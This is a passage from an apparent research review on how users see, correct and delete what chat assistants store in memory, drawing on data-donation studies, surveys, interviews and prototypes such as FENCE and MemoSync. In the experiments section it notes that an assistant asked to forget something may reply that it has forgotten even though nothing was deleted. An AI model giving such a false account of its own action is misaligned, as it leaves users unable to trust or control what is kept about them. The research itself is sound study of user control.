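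Zaman and Hoque replaced identifying details in their examples but kept the wording. These examples are more useful than the totals. In one, a question about a passing illness became a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". If the user ever saw this note, they would easily spot that it was out of date.

Dash and colleagues propose a tool, Attribution Shield, that acts before a memory is stored. It predicts what ChatGPT might store from a message and suggests a less personal version. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o judged at least 94% of the rewrites less revealing than the originals, and the researchers found that about nine in ten still got a useful answer. This spares users from cleaning up later, but they have to consider a rewrite while trying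 to ask something, and the omitted fact is unavailable to ChatGPT even when remembering it would help.

### Why 84% grounded doesn't mean 16% wrong

Dash and colleagues describe 84% of memories as directly grounded in what users said. It is easy to read this as meaning that 84% of entries were accurate and 16% were not. But the figure is an average of word overlap. For each entry, the researchers calculated the share of its words that also appeared in the user's text:

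overlap = words in the entry that also appear in the user's text ÷ all words in the entry

The average was 47% when they compared an entry only with the message that triggered it. Adding the user's earlier messages in that conversation raised it to 63%, and also adding earlier memories from the conversation raised it to 70%. It reached 84% when they used the user's full history, including past memories.

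Word overlap can't measure error, as two made-up examples show. If someone writes "I am vegetarian" and ChatGPT saves "User is vegetarian", the entry is true, but only one of its three words matches. If someone writes "My sister wants to move to Berlin" and ChatGPT saves "User wants to move to Berlin", the entry is false, even though five of its six words match.

The researchers' other test comes closer. They had GPT-4o judge how well the user's history supported each entry:

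| GPT-4o's judgment | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Two researchers checked 50 of these judgments, ten at each of the five points on the original scale. They agreed with each other 99% of the time and with the model about 94% of the time. The bottom two rows total roughly 185 entries, or about three per user on average.

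Those three are worth reviewing, but they are not necessarily wrong. Some came from uploaded files that the judge could not see. In another case, a user asked for a more interesting occupation for someone, apparently a character in a story. ChatGPT chose creative director at a sustainable fashion brand and saved that choice as a memory. GPT-4o compared the entry with the user's message alone and rated it weakly supported, because the user had never mentioned fashion. The entry may be a correct record of the story, but it is not worth keeping.

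Entries in the top row can also be wrong, because an entry can match what the user said and still be false or out of date. The true error rate could be above or below 9%. To measure it, researchers would have to show people their own entries and ask which were false, and none of these studies describes doing that.

### How long a file the user would have to read

Users had an average of about 32 entries each in Dash and colleagues' sample (2,050 ÷ 65) and about 16 in Garimella's (12,112 ÷ 766). A user could read a list of either length in one sitting, though checking each entry takes longer.

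The samples differ mainly in how much people used ChatGPT. The 300 donors in Karnam and colleagues' collection averaged 461 conversations, while the 1,252 in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's averaged 162. If the 80 people whom Dash and colleagues studied were typical of the 300, then ChatGPT wrote about six memories per 100 conversations in both groups. At that rate, people who use ChatGPT more would have more memories to review.

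The number of memories also varies widely between users, which averages don't show. Garimella built profiles only for the 577 of his 766 users who had at least three memories, so the other 189, about a quarter, had just one or two. The 577 averaged about 20.

All of these numbers come from exports, which show what ChatGPT wrote over time and may not match what is on the settings page today. The page could list fewer memories than the export suggests, because users delete entries and ChatGPT updates old ones. It could also list more, because a saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, while the export no longer includes that chat or its record of ChatGPT writing the memory. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without seeing the donors' settings pages.

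### What exports can show about review

A request to forget something should appear in the export, because the user types it into a chat. Dash and colleagues included "forget" in their search terms but give only a total for all the terms. So at most 84 of their 2,050 entries, from at most 25 people, followed a detected request to forget. The real number is probably much smaller, because the 84 also include every "remember" and "save". But the search would miss a correction such as "No, I moved last year", which contains none of the listed terms. Zaman and Hoque also searched for "forget" without reporting it separately. Both teams could probably produce a count from data they already have.

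Deletions on the settings page are harder to find, because they happen outside any chat. Karnam and colleagues list profile details, conversations, shared conversations, ratings of responses, and uploaded or generated files as the contents of an export, but no log of deleted memories. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* mentions chat history and "other relevant account data", but no record of changes to memory. OpenAI keeps temporary logs of deleted memories, but doesn't describe them as part of the export.

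Researchers also cannot infer a deletion from a gap in the chats. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a study of how to erase what assistants remember, found that a fact stayed in the original chat after the user had removed it from saved memories and asked ChatGPT to forget it. In an export, a memory deleted a year ago can therefore look the same as one still in use.

Researchers could address this limitation by asking donors to copy their memory page on the day they export their data. An entry that appeared in the export but not on the page would be a possible deletion, although ChatGPT might have merged or rewritten it. Counting the donors with such entries would give a first estimate of how many people have ever deleted a memory.

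It would still miss people who reviewed their memories and changed nothing, because the export files that Karnam and colleagues list include no record of visits to the settings page.

Fifteen of Dash and colleagues' 80 users had no memories at all, and neither did nearly four in ten people in the larger collection. Zaman and Hoque suggest that some had turned memory off, which would be evidence of user control. But a quarter of the people in the larger collection had 15 conversations or fewer, so ChatGPT may have had little to save.

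None of these studies reports how often people asked the assistant to forget something, visited the settings page or deleted memories there. Even a careful count might underestimate how often the general public does these things, because people who guard their data closely seem unlikely to sell their whole chat history for a few dollars and may also check their memories most.

Zaman and Hoque wrote in September 2026 that, as far as they knew, ChatGPT's export no longer contained memory entries. If so, researchers can't use new donations to study the summaries that are replacing the old list.

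## Interviews and surveys: whether users know about, open and change their memories

Chat exports don't record visits to the memory page, so researchers have to ask people how often they review their memories. No survey appears to have published representative figures for how many users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini know about memory, open the page, change an entry or switch the feature off. Researchers have asked related questions, though, and have interviewed several dozen people at length. The interviews help explain why someone might not use the page, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people don't.

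### What the surveys asked

Four surveys come closest to measuring whether users know about, open and change their stored memories. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) sent 800 chatbot users to their own memory settings as part of a study of how personalization changes answers. In *Cybersecurity Assessment of ChatGPT's Memory Feature*, Ghimire, Dhungana and colleagues at Northern Kentucky University surveyed 150 people about what they knew of the feature. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) asked British chatbot users about their privacy habits. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026) is the largest of the four, but the company offers a rival chat service and markets itself on privacy.

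| Survey | Sample | Knowing about memory | Opening the memory page | Changing entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 400 ChatGPT and 400 Gemini users in the US | Asked; no answers in the paper | Participants opened it on instruction | Asked about plans only; no answers in the paper |
| Ghimire and colleagues | 150 people, mainly college students | Many were unaware | Most lacked detailed knowledge of how to manage memory | No figure |
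| Malki and colleagues | 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least monthly | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered; 31% had deleted their chat history |
| DuckDuckGo | 1,944 US adults, June 2026 | No published result | No published result | No published result |

Wang and colleagues came closest to the missing figure. They had each ChatGPT user open "Manage memories" in the settings and count the rows there. They then asked, "Did you know that ChatGPT had this memory feature?" and asked anyone with at least one row whether they planned to remove anything, "for instance, due to privacy reasons". Gemini users got very similar instructions and questions. The paper has a different focus and doesn't report the answers, but the researchers have released their anonymised data, so someone could count them.

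That count would have several limitations. Participants had just seen the page when they said whether they had known about the feature, which probably made them more likely to say yes. Nobody asked whether they had opened the page before that day. They also had to make sure memory was on, but the study didn't record whether it had been off, so people who had already switched it off can't be distinguished from the rest. Only 800 of the 1,606 people who started the survey finished it. Some dropped out because they didn't want to log in to a chatbot account, and they may have been warier than the people who stayed. Wang and colleagues drew their sample in equal parts from Black women, Black men, White women and White men, so it does not match the US population.

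The Northern Kentucky survey distinguished between knowing that memory exists, knowing how to check it, and knowing what it contained. Some people were broadly aware of the feature, but most didn't know in detail how to manage it. People who don't know how to reach the page have presumably not opened it, so this is indirect evidence that review was uncommon in this group. *Assessing Cybersecurity Awareness of ChatGPT's New Memory Feature*, an abstract from the same university in the 2024–25 academic year, describes the same pattern in a mostly student sample. Students probably know ChatGPT better than most people do, which suggests that the general public would have done worse. However, the feature was new at the time.

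DuckDuckGo's survey had by far the best sample. It ran for ten days, with quotas to match the US census on age, gender and region, and a reported margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points. DuckDuckGo asked whether people knew six facts about how companies handle chats, including that deletion settings differ between providers, and 43% knew none of them. The published results contain nothing about memory pages. One question about them would have supplied the figure missing from all the other research.

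### Four beliefs about what an assistant remembers

Shuning Zhang and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27 and mostly students, for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, looks up stored text and adds it to a language model's input.) The interviews centred on ChatGPT. The researchers sorted the responses into four mental models, or informal ideas of how something works, but didn't count how many people held each one. Each model gives users a different reason to open the memory page or ignore it.

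A substantial group believed that memory lasts for a single conversation. One interviewee said it exists "in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues". This is a fair description of the context window, but not of saved memory. People who believe it have no reason to look for a page of stored notes. If the assistant is stuck on a bad instruction, they can open a new chat, but a saved note would still apply there, and could do so even if they deleted the old chat. The researchers also worry that these users will say more because they expect it all to vanish when they close the window.

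Other interviewees thought of memory as training. They believed that the model absorbs each conversation into its general knowledge and might reveal it to strangers. They confused storing notes for one user with training later models, both of which companies do with chats. Someone with this belief may see no point in deleting a stored memory because they think the model has already learned it. They might also look for the setting that stops training, which doesn't affect memory. The same confusion can lead users to expect too much from deletion. Almost half of Malki and colleagues' participants expected that deleting their chats would remove what the model had learned from them, either at once or within a few days.

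A third group imagined the assistant actively processing what users tell it. One of them, who worked in software engineering, described a system that analyses a conversation, extracts the points it needs and stores them in a separate "memory". That is close to how ChatGPT's saved memories work, and it gives users a good reason to check what is stored, since a summary can be wrong. The same person doubted that deleting a memory removes it from the company's database. Another member of the group gave a less accurate description, with past text accumulating in front of each new question, in which case there would be no notes to review.

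Finally, some participants said they did not know. One was unsure whether ChatGPT had a memory at all, and another, who worked on AI research, had never used the feature.

Most of these beliefs would discourage people from opening the memory page, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare interviewees' beliefs with whether they had opened it. They report directly on only one of the 18 interviewees' use of the page. This person had "just enabled the function, and never opened the management interface", which shows that someone can know about memory and choose to turn it on without going on to review it. The researchers also describe their participants as better educated than average, and memory has since become more prominent in all three products, so users today could hold a quite different mix of beliefs.

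### Surprise at the contents

Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from diverse backgrounds for *AI Never Forgets*. Most of them found that what ChatGPT remembered about them was worse than they had expected, which communication researchers call a negative expectancy violation.

In summarising their findings, Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the 20 participants had looked at their memories before the interview. Participants' surprise does not show whether they had looked. A person who had never opened the page would be surprised, but so might one who had read a short list a year earlier and now found a long one. The safer conclusion is that most participants were not up to date with what was stored about them, whether or not they had reviewed it before.

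Participants also thought that ChatGPT's memory, unlike human memory, was detailed, accurate and unable to forget. The belief in its accuracy could contribute to rubber-stamping, because someone who expects the entries to be correct will probably check the list for embarrassing or private ones and may pass over one that is merely false.

### People who wanted an assistant to forget

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents in which people had told an AI assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. The 146 participants were adults in the United States, and only people who had had this experience could take part. The incidents therefore can't show how common the wish is or how often people act on it. The number of people turned away would have given a rough idea of how common it is, but the researchers don't include that number in their account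 of the recruitment.

The survey first had people tick off what they had used AI for, to help them remember a real event. They then described what they had disclosed, what they had expected at the time, and when and why they changed their minds. The researchers sorted the answers into 15 categories. Some, such as health and finances, are familiar from privacy law, but others, such as negative self-image and tensions with people outside the family, rarely appear on official lists of sensitive information. Users may also object to only some details within a subject. For example, a user may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in tech but not that they are looking for another job. A default filter for health and religion would miss notes like these, so users would have to find them themselves.

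Some participants found out only afterwards that the assistant had kept what they said, and others had not thought about storage while typing. Several had written while distressed, drunk or short of sleep. People in that state are unlikely to choose a temporary chat before they start, so any protection has to come afterwards.

Users who tried to remove something described searching through long lists of memories, hunting for the right conversation and failing to reach the delete controls. Even after deleting the information or asking the assistant to forget it, sometimes repeatedly, people were unsure whether it was "truly gone". Others did nothing because they didn't know which action would work or felt that it was too late once they had pressed send.

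Xu and colleagues identify a few participants who made each complaint but give no totals. The questions about what people had tried were optional, so a total would cover only those who chose to answer. People also remember a frustrating deletion more easily than a quick, successful one, so answers to a survey question about a memorable incident will tend to describe the frustrating ones.

Even so, these people had a strong reason to manage what an assistant knew about them, and some of them gave up. Users with only a vague interest in their memories seem unlikely to try harder. The incidents all concern things that people had said themselves, so they provide little evidence about another important part of review, which is whether users notice and correct notes that the assistant got wrong.

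### Wanting control and using it

People in all three studies wanted more control over memory. Zhang and colleagues' interviewees wanted to decide what the assistant adds, see a warning when a new memory conflicts with an old one, set memories to expire, and browse them like a book with a table of contents. Chen and colleagues' participants wanted memory to be easier to see and reach. Xu and colleagues' participants wanted confirmation that a deletion had happened. In *Before Bringing It Up*, an interview study of AI companions, one user wanted the companion to ask before each use of a memory, while others cared more about inspecting, correcting and deleting what it had kept. None of them objected to being asked. The researchers say these interviews don't show how common such wishes are.

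There is far less evidence that people use the controls they have. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees had never opened the page, and some of the others asked for things that already existed. One wanted something like a browser's incognito window, and two wanted simple, direct deletion, but ChatGPT already had temporary chats and a way to delete single memories. These interviewees may have been thinking of other assistants, since most of them used several, or they may have wanted better versions of ChatGPT's controls. Quite possibly, though, they had never found those controls.

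Asking for more control also takes less effort than using it. Interviewees describing their ideal memory system can easily name another feature, but approving every new note would take a little of their attention every day. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that more control can bring more mental effort and what they call privacy fatigue. The demand for control is good evidence that people dislike being left out of decisions about their memories, but it is of very little use for predicting how often they would open a better memory page.

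Malki and colleagues' survey measured this gap for related controls rather than for memory itself. All but one of the 211 participants were current or past ChatGPT users. The researchers kept the word "privacy" out of the recruitment material to avoid attracting people who were especially concerned about it. On average, participants had taken 1.4 of the eight steps the survey listed for protecting their data.

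| Control | Knew about it | Had used it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting chat history | 49% | 31% |
| Opting out of model training | 29% | 7% |

If everyone who had used a control also knew about it, then nearly two thirds of the people who knew they could delete their chats had done so, but only a quarter of those who knew about the training opt-out had used it. Knowing about a control is not enough to make people use it, and the share who do varies a lot between controls.

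The 31% figure for deleting chats could overstate or understate how many people review their memories. People delete chats to tidy a list or to hide something from whoever shares their computer, and can do so without reading any memories. Someone could also check their memories every month and never delete a chat.

### Why people might leave the page alone

Ignorance is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Interviewees in China didn't know whether the feature existed, students in Kentucky didn't know how to manage it, and about half of the British participants didn't know they could delete their chats, which is a more familiar function than editing a memory. Ignorance would also explain why people request controls they already have. But it can't be the whole explanation, because one interviewee switched memory on and never looked at it, and many people knew about the training opt-out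 but didn't use it.

The role of effort is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues' instructions show that users could reach ChatGPT's old list in a few clicks, through the profile icon, settings, "Personalization" and then "Manage memories". Most lists are short enough to read in one sitting. The people who complained about effort in Xu and colleagues' survey wanted to find every trace of one disclosure and be sure it was gone, which is more demanding than reading the list. So effort probably does more to explain why people abandon a deletion than why they never open the page. But a few clicks can be enough to put off someone who doesn't expect to find anything interesting.

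Some people are probably content with what the assistant has stored. Garimella found that most donated memories were mundane. Ghimire and colleagues examined 297 pieces of stored information from 55 accounts. Of these pieces, 11% were rated low in accuracy and 18% lacking in relevance, though it is unclear from their poster whether the account holders or the researchers did the rating. Three quarters of Malki and colleagues' participants were at most slightly concerned about companies training models on their chats. Of the 347 answers to their open questions about privacy difficulties and solutions, Malki and colleagues set aside 107 because the person had written "No" or something equally uninformative.

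Contentment is a more plausible reason for not returning to the memory page than for never opening it, because people can't be satisfied with contents they haven't seen. They can only assume that the contents are harmless. Most of Chen and colleagues' 20 participants were unhappy when they found out what was there, though taking part in a study about privacy may have made them more critical than they would have been at home.

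Resignation is the belief that nothing a user does will make a difference. Malki and colleagues found it in participants' open-ended answers, where people expressed cynicism about privacy and felt overwhelmed by the technology, and they cite earlier research warning that outsiders can mistake this for not caring. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 39% of people said they had no trust in large AI companies to protect their data. But people can distrust a company and still believe that its delete button works. Only 10% of Malki and colleagues' participants thought that opting out of training would have no effect, and almost all expected the company to erase deleted chats permanently within a few days. If anything, these people had too much faith in the controls. The doubts in Xu and colleagues' survey came from people who had already wanted something deleted, and several had tried more than once to delete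 it. Resignation may therefore set in mostly after people try to delete something, which would make it a reason they give up on review rather than a reason they never start.

On this evidence, users who have never opened the page most likely don't know about it or have no pressing reason to look. Effort and doubt matter more for users who have opened it and want something removed. This ranking is a judgment, because no study has asked a large group of people who knew about the page why they hadn't opened it.

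### What interviews cannot show about frequency

The interview studies recruited people who had something to say. Zhang and colleagues advertised online for volunteers, Xu and colleagues screened for people with a particular regret, and the participants in *Before Bringing It Up* were mostly devoted users of companion apps. One of those participants, who used the Chinese assistants Doubao and DeepSeek, reported unwelcome uses of memory "every three or four days". That frequency cannot be generalized to ChatGPT's users, and neither can the case of the one interviewee who had never opened the memory page.

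A small sample would give an imprecise estimate even if its participants were chosen at random. If 10 of 20 randomly chosen ChatGPT users had opened their memory page, the true share among all users could plausibly be anywhere between 30% and 70%. If 500 of 1,000 had, the estimate would be accurate to about 3 percentage points.

People also report their own use of settings unreliably. Some will say they have checked their memories because it sounds responsible, some will have forgotten a quick visit two years ago, and a few will be thinking of a different page. Zhang and colleagues found that participants confused saved memories with the text of the current conversation, even in an interview about the subject. In a survey, someone with that confusion might answer "yes, I've looked at what it remembers" after scrolling up through an old chat. Showing a picture of the memory page beside the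 question would help.

The existing studies also mostly cover ChatGPT and its older list of saved memories. None reports how many Claude users know about memory or have opened Anthropic's list of topics. The only survey evidence on Gemini's memory appears to be answers that Wang and colleagues collected but did not publish, and their Gemini participants responded before Google introduced its Memory summary.

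To fill the gap, a survey would need to ask when people last opened the memory page and what they did there. Asking only whether they have ever opened it would group people who looked once in 2024 with people who check every month. The survey would also need to separate people who have stored memories from those who have none, and ask whether they read the entries or just scrolled past them, though few people can answer that accurately.

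## Experiments: what people do when asked to manage an assistant's memory

In an experiment, researchers can watch people manage an assistant's memory instead of asking them to recall whether they ever did. But the task gives participants a reason to look at memory that they may not have in ordinary life, so experiments can't show how often users review their stored memories on their own. Most published experiments record which controls people use and how they rate them, and very few check whether people's decisions are right.

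### Fifteen people with something to forget

Xu and colleagues, who collected the incidents in which people wanted an assistant to forget something, also tested 15 people in video calls of about an hour. All used AI at least weekly and had wanted an assistant not to keep something they had shared. Each took remote control of a researcher's screen, which showed a chat app set up with 12 saved memories and eight old conversations to look like an established account.

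The researchers wrote a fictional situation for each participant, based on an incident that person had reported. In one example, a partner keeps cancelling plans at the last minute, and the user asks how to bring it up without starting an argument. Participants sent a prepared message and then had to assume they didn't want the assistant to keep the information. They could take any action, or none, while thinking aloud.

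Each participant did the task with two versions of the app, and the order varied between participants. One version had ordinary controls for reviewing memories after they were saved. The other added FENCE, a prototype that keeps chosen categories of information out of memory.

With the ordinary controls, only three of the 15 participants found the memory page unaided. Seven asked the assistant to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation. The other three tried something else in the chat or did nothing the researchers could clearly classify.

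Deleting a memory does not delete the conversation it came from, and the memory can remain after the conversation is deleted. Asking the assistant to forget something works only if the model triggers a deletion, and it may reply that it has forgotten even if nothing was deleted.

One participant asked the assistant to forget a phone number and then tested whether it could recall the number. The assistant said it couldn't, but the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant didn't believe the assistant. Another deleted both the memory and the conversation to "cover my bases", but still wasn't sure the information was gone.

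Users therefore most often chose the action that gave them the least to check. Xu and colleagues report which controls people chose, but not how often deletion failed to remove the information.

The study also doesn't give a reliable rate for finding the page. Even if the 15 participants had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 45%. Participants were using an unfamiliar app, which probably made the page harder to find. On the other hand, the researchers had told them there was something to manage, which users at home aren't told.

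### How FENCE applies a standing rule

FENCE asks users to decide about kinds of information in advance, instead of about each memory afterwards. It works as follows.

1. Before the first chat, the user sees 15 categories, including health, finances, romantic relationships and negative self-image. All are selected for protection, and the user deselects any that the assistant may remember.
2. When the user sends a message, a small language model called Qwen3.5-9B decides which categories it belongs to. A message about a breakup that asks whether to seek medical help might match three: emotional vulnerability, romantic relationships and health.
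3. If any of these is a category the user has protected, FENCE puts the whole conversation into a state called Vanishing. Nothing from it enters memory, and the app deletes the conversation after 24 hours, or after up to a week if the user prefers.
4. A banner above the message box names the categories and explains what will happen.
5. The user can overrule the decision. "Protected" keeps the conversation in the history but out of memory, and "Normal" lets it contribute to memory as usual.

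A separate model still reads the conversation and answers, so the user gets advice about the breakup without leaving a note about it.

Claude's default on sensitive topics applies the same idea in a commercial product, but covers fewer kinds of information. Four participants chose to protect all 15 categories, while one left professional background unprotected to avoid explaining it again in every chat.

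Standing rules like this one can replace item-by-item review for keeping private information out of memory, but not for correcting mistakes. FENCE would let through "User likes Nirvana" and "prefers short, simple answers" even if they were false, because neither fits any of the 15 categories.

### What the ratings show

Participants filled in the same questionnaire after each version. The table shows the median ratings and how many people rated FENCE better than, the same as, or worse than the ordinary controls. For mental effort, a lower score is better.

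| Measure | Ordinary controls | FENCE | Better / same / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (out of 7) | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10 / 2 / 3 |
| Trust (out of 5) | 3 | 4 | 10 / 3 / 2 |
| Understanding what the system remembers (out of 5) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12 / 2 / 1 |
| Mental effort (out of 9) | 4 | 3 | 7 / 6 / 2 |

The improvements in usability, trust and understanding were statistically significant after a correction for testing four measures. The fall in mental effort was not (p = .288), so the evidence that FENCE saves work is weak. The interviews suggest this was because people, though they had less to monitor, had to choose categories and decide when to make an exception.

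The clearest gain was in understanding why the system had or hadn't saved something. After seeing FENCE handle sensitive information as promised, one participant saw "no point in me following up further". That is sensible if the system is reliable, but it means this person might not notice when it fails.

Satisfaction can be a misleading measure of memory controls, because people can be fairly happy with controls they have mostly missed. The group that used the ordinary version gave it a median usability score of 5.75 out of 7, although only one person in five had found the memory page.

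### How well models recognise the categories

A standing rule protects users only if the software recognises what the rule covers. Xu and colleagues tested this on 1,300 messages: 50 synthetic messages and 20 from real users for each of 15 categories, plus 250 with nothing sensitive in them. Three researchers decided whether each message belonged to each category, which made 19,500 yes-or-no decisions. All three agreed on 93% of them, and they settled the rest by majority vote.

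Four models then made the same decisions. Precision is the share of a model's flags that were right, and recall is the share of true cases it flagged.

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | .944 | .664 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | .931 | .644 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (used in the prototype) | .817 | .682 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .796 | .439 |

Of every 100 category decisions that Gemini 3.8 Flash flags, about 66 are flagged correctly. Those 66 are 94.4% of the roughly 70 true cases, so the model misses about four. Qwen3.5-9B, which the prototype uses, is right about 68 times per 100 flags but misses about 15 true cases. The prototype would therefore miss nearly four times as many true cases per 100 flags as a version with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

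A wrong flag makes no difference if FENCE would withhold the conversation anyway, so the 34 wrong flags could lead to fewer than 34 wrongly withheld conversations. For example, if a user has protected romantic relationships, FENCE would withhold a conversation about a breakup whether or not the message also gets a mistaken "negative self-image" label. Similarly, a missed category does no harm if another one catches the message.

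In everyday use, though, a larger share of flags could be wrong, because the researchers put many sensitive messages in the test. About one in ten decisions in the test was a true case, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 5.6% of the rest. If only one in a hundred were a true case and the false alarm rate stayed the same, only about 15% of flags would be right. The real figure would probably be higher, because many of the false alarms probably came from messages that were sensitive in some related way, which are also rarer in ordinary chats.

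The models also did much worse on decisions where the three researchers disagreed. Gemini 3.8 Flash's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to yes and no cases, fell from .971 to .660 on these decisions, and random guessing would score .5. One difficult case was whether a severe workplace injury counts as a traumatic experience. No model can settle that reliably for everyone, because users would disagree about what counts.

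A correct label also doesn't show whether a user wants the assistant to remember something. One participant pointed out that a novelist may want an assistant to remember a character's traumatic past. FENCE leaves such exceptions to the user.

Predicting what an assistant should remember, without a rule from the user, seems to be harder. *ConMem* (2026) describes a system that tests a possible memory in simulated future conversations and judges whether it helps or causes harm. On 1,079 memories from synthetic conversations, its decisions about what to admit were 75% accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 64%. The two tests used different material, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap fits the idea behind FENCE, in which the user supplies the preference and the model only has to recognise the subject.

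### Objections to FENCE

The experiment had only 15 participants, far too few to show how the public would behave. Xu and colleagues treat the ratings as comparisons within the group, and the design is reasonable for that purpose because each person tried both versions. However, all the participants had already wanted an assistant to forget something, so they were more likely than most people to see why FENCE might be useful.

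The invented scenarios were justified because they spared people from typing their real secrets into a research app, but they also made the test easier for FENCE. Participants chose their categories just before sending a sensitive message and had nothing at stake if the system got it wrong. A real user might choose the categories months earlier and forget them.

Several participants expected a standing rule to save more work as memories built up. That is plausible, but it was only a prediction, because nobody used FENCE for more than an hour. Longer trials are feasible. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 19 people used an emotional-support companion for 14 days, producing 1,093 recorded sessions. That study didn't test memory review, but it found that the companion sometimes failed to retain users' corrections, which a single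 session would be unlikely to reveal.

The most serious objection to FENCE's design is that one sentence can keep a whole conversation out of memory. A participant with chats going back months or years called this "not ideal", and another suggested removing only the identifying details. Xu and colleagues chose to withhold whole conversations because this gives users a clear boundary and keeps the context available for the current reply. They also argue that withholding too much is safer than withholding too little, because users can restore what FENCE withheld more easily than they can undo an unwanted memory.

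That argument holds only if the user notices in time. By default, a user who ignores the banner on a wrongly flagged conversation loses the conversation after 24 hours. FENCE therefore still relies on a form of user review, although the user checks a label beside the current chat instead of searching a file. Making "Protected" the default would remove most of this risk, but the conversation would stay visible to anyone else who uses the account.

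### Whether people understand the rules they choose

A standing rule can also go wrong because the user misunderstands it. *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (Tonni, 2026) tested this with 20 adults, all classmates or friends of the researchers. In a fictional example, an assistant remembered that someone had bought a desk to fit a temporary workspace. Participants set a rule for when the assistant could use this fact in recommendations: never, only for the same task, or for any task. They then saw a preview of their rule, which showed one use it allowed and one it blocked.

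Next, they predicted whether the assistant would use the fact when recommending a lamp for the workspace and a bookcase for a new apartment. Ten of the 20 were wrong or unsure about at least one. Four people expected the assistant to use the fact where their rule blocked it, and four expected their rule to block a use that it allowed. None of those ten said the outcomes matched what they wanted, compared with nine of the other ten.

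The previews gave people little help, because every available rule would block the example shown as blocked. When Tonni listed all 39 possible previews for one rule, 36 had this flaw. A more useful preview would show a case on which the rules differ, such as the bookcase, but nobody has tested whether it would reduce mistakes. Half of the participants finished the survey in 41 seconds or less, so haste may explain some of the errors.

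This small pilot is one of the few studies of memory controls to compare people's answers with a correct one. It suggests that a single well-meant choice may not do what the user intended. Tonni cites a related study of AI agents by Yan (2026), which found that permission rules written by users blocked less overreach than reviewing each action, because most of the rules required the agent to ask.

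### Asking before anything is stored

The largest experiment on approval before storage concerns coding agents, which write and edit software for a user. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemoSync*, had 132 people build parts of two rental websites with an agent, over four sessions that took about two hours in total. All had used AI coding assistants before. The researchers divided them into three equal groups:

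- With automatic memory, the agent saved what it liked. Participants could read a summary and ask for changes in the chat, much as ChatGPT users can now.
- With an editable file, the participant and the agent could both change a plain-text list of notes.
- With MemoSync, the agent proposed memories and stored nothing until the participant approved it. MemoSync also listed the memories it planned to use before each task, cited them while working and checked afterwards whether it had followed them.

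After each session, participants went through the stored memories and rated how closely each one matched what they had wanted. The researchers converted these ratings into percentages.

| | Automatic memory | Editable file | MemoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between stored text and what the user wanted | 78% | 66% | 88% |
| Score on the coding tasks | 48% | 51% | 60% |
| Times a participant inspected memory | 7.3 | 8.7 | 70.3 |
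| Approvals, edits and other changes per participant | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 | 25.3 |

People in the automatic and file groups rarely changed their stored memories, even though they had just completed a tutorial on how memory worked and thought some entries were not what they wanted. They must have known about the entries, because they had to rate them four times. This is some of the best evidence that people don't correct an assistant's memory just because they can see and edit it.

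MemoSync users took far more actions, partly because the design required them to. The 25.3 actions include approvals as well as edits, so the count doesn't show how often people rejected a proposal or whether they should have. The researchers found no difference in perceived workload between the groups. They also warn that MemoSync combines several features, so approval before storage may not have caused the improvement in scores.

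Besides satisfaction, the experiment measured whether participants knew what the agent was doing. Participants estimated how much each memory had affected the finished code, and an AI evaluator checked the code. On a five-point scale, MemoSync users were off by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.42 for users of automatic memory and 0.38 for users of the file. Showing people which notes an assistant is using can evidently help them understand what it is doing.

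Another measure is less useful for judging how well people review memories. Participants rated how accurately they thought the agent remembered each listed entry, and MemoSync users scored highest, at 94%. But every entry shown was in memory, so the correct rating was always 5 out of 5, and someone who gave every entry a 5 without thinking would have scored 100%.

Zhang and colleagues also provide evidence on how people's desire to approve memories changes. Before designing MemoSync, they interviewed 12 developers, all of whom wanted the agent to ask before it stored anything. Later, nine developers used the finished system in their own work for a week. They valued being involved, but some wanted fewer confirmations. One said that if they told the agent to prefer a certain style of variable name, the system should simply save that. Saving explicit requests without asking would remove very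 few of the questions, because the system initiated almost all the memories in the donated ChatGPT records. It might still be a good compromise, since such requests need little checking and users would still approve what the assistant infers.

### Flagging entries that need attention

MemoAnalyzer, an earlier prototype described in *Ghost of the past* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), points users to the information most likely to worry them. The study began with interviews of 40 people recruited through a Chinese university. Thirty-five had never opened the memory management page. Of the five who had, three deleted everything and two kept everything.

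Neither approach sorts good entries from bad ones. People who keep everything may be approving entries without checking them, and deleting everything removes the correct notes along with the wrong ones. Five people are too few to show what users typically do, and most participants were students when ChatGPT's memory was new. But the result is a good reason not to count every visit to the page, or every deletion, as careful review.

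MemoAnalyzer appears beside the chat after each message and lists private facts that a model could infer from the user's messages and memories. Redder items are more sensitive, and more solid colours indicate higher model confidence. Clicking an item shows the phrases it was inferred from, which the user can edit or delete.

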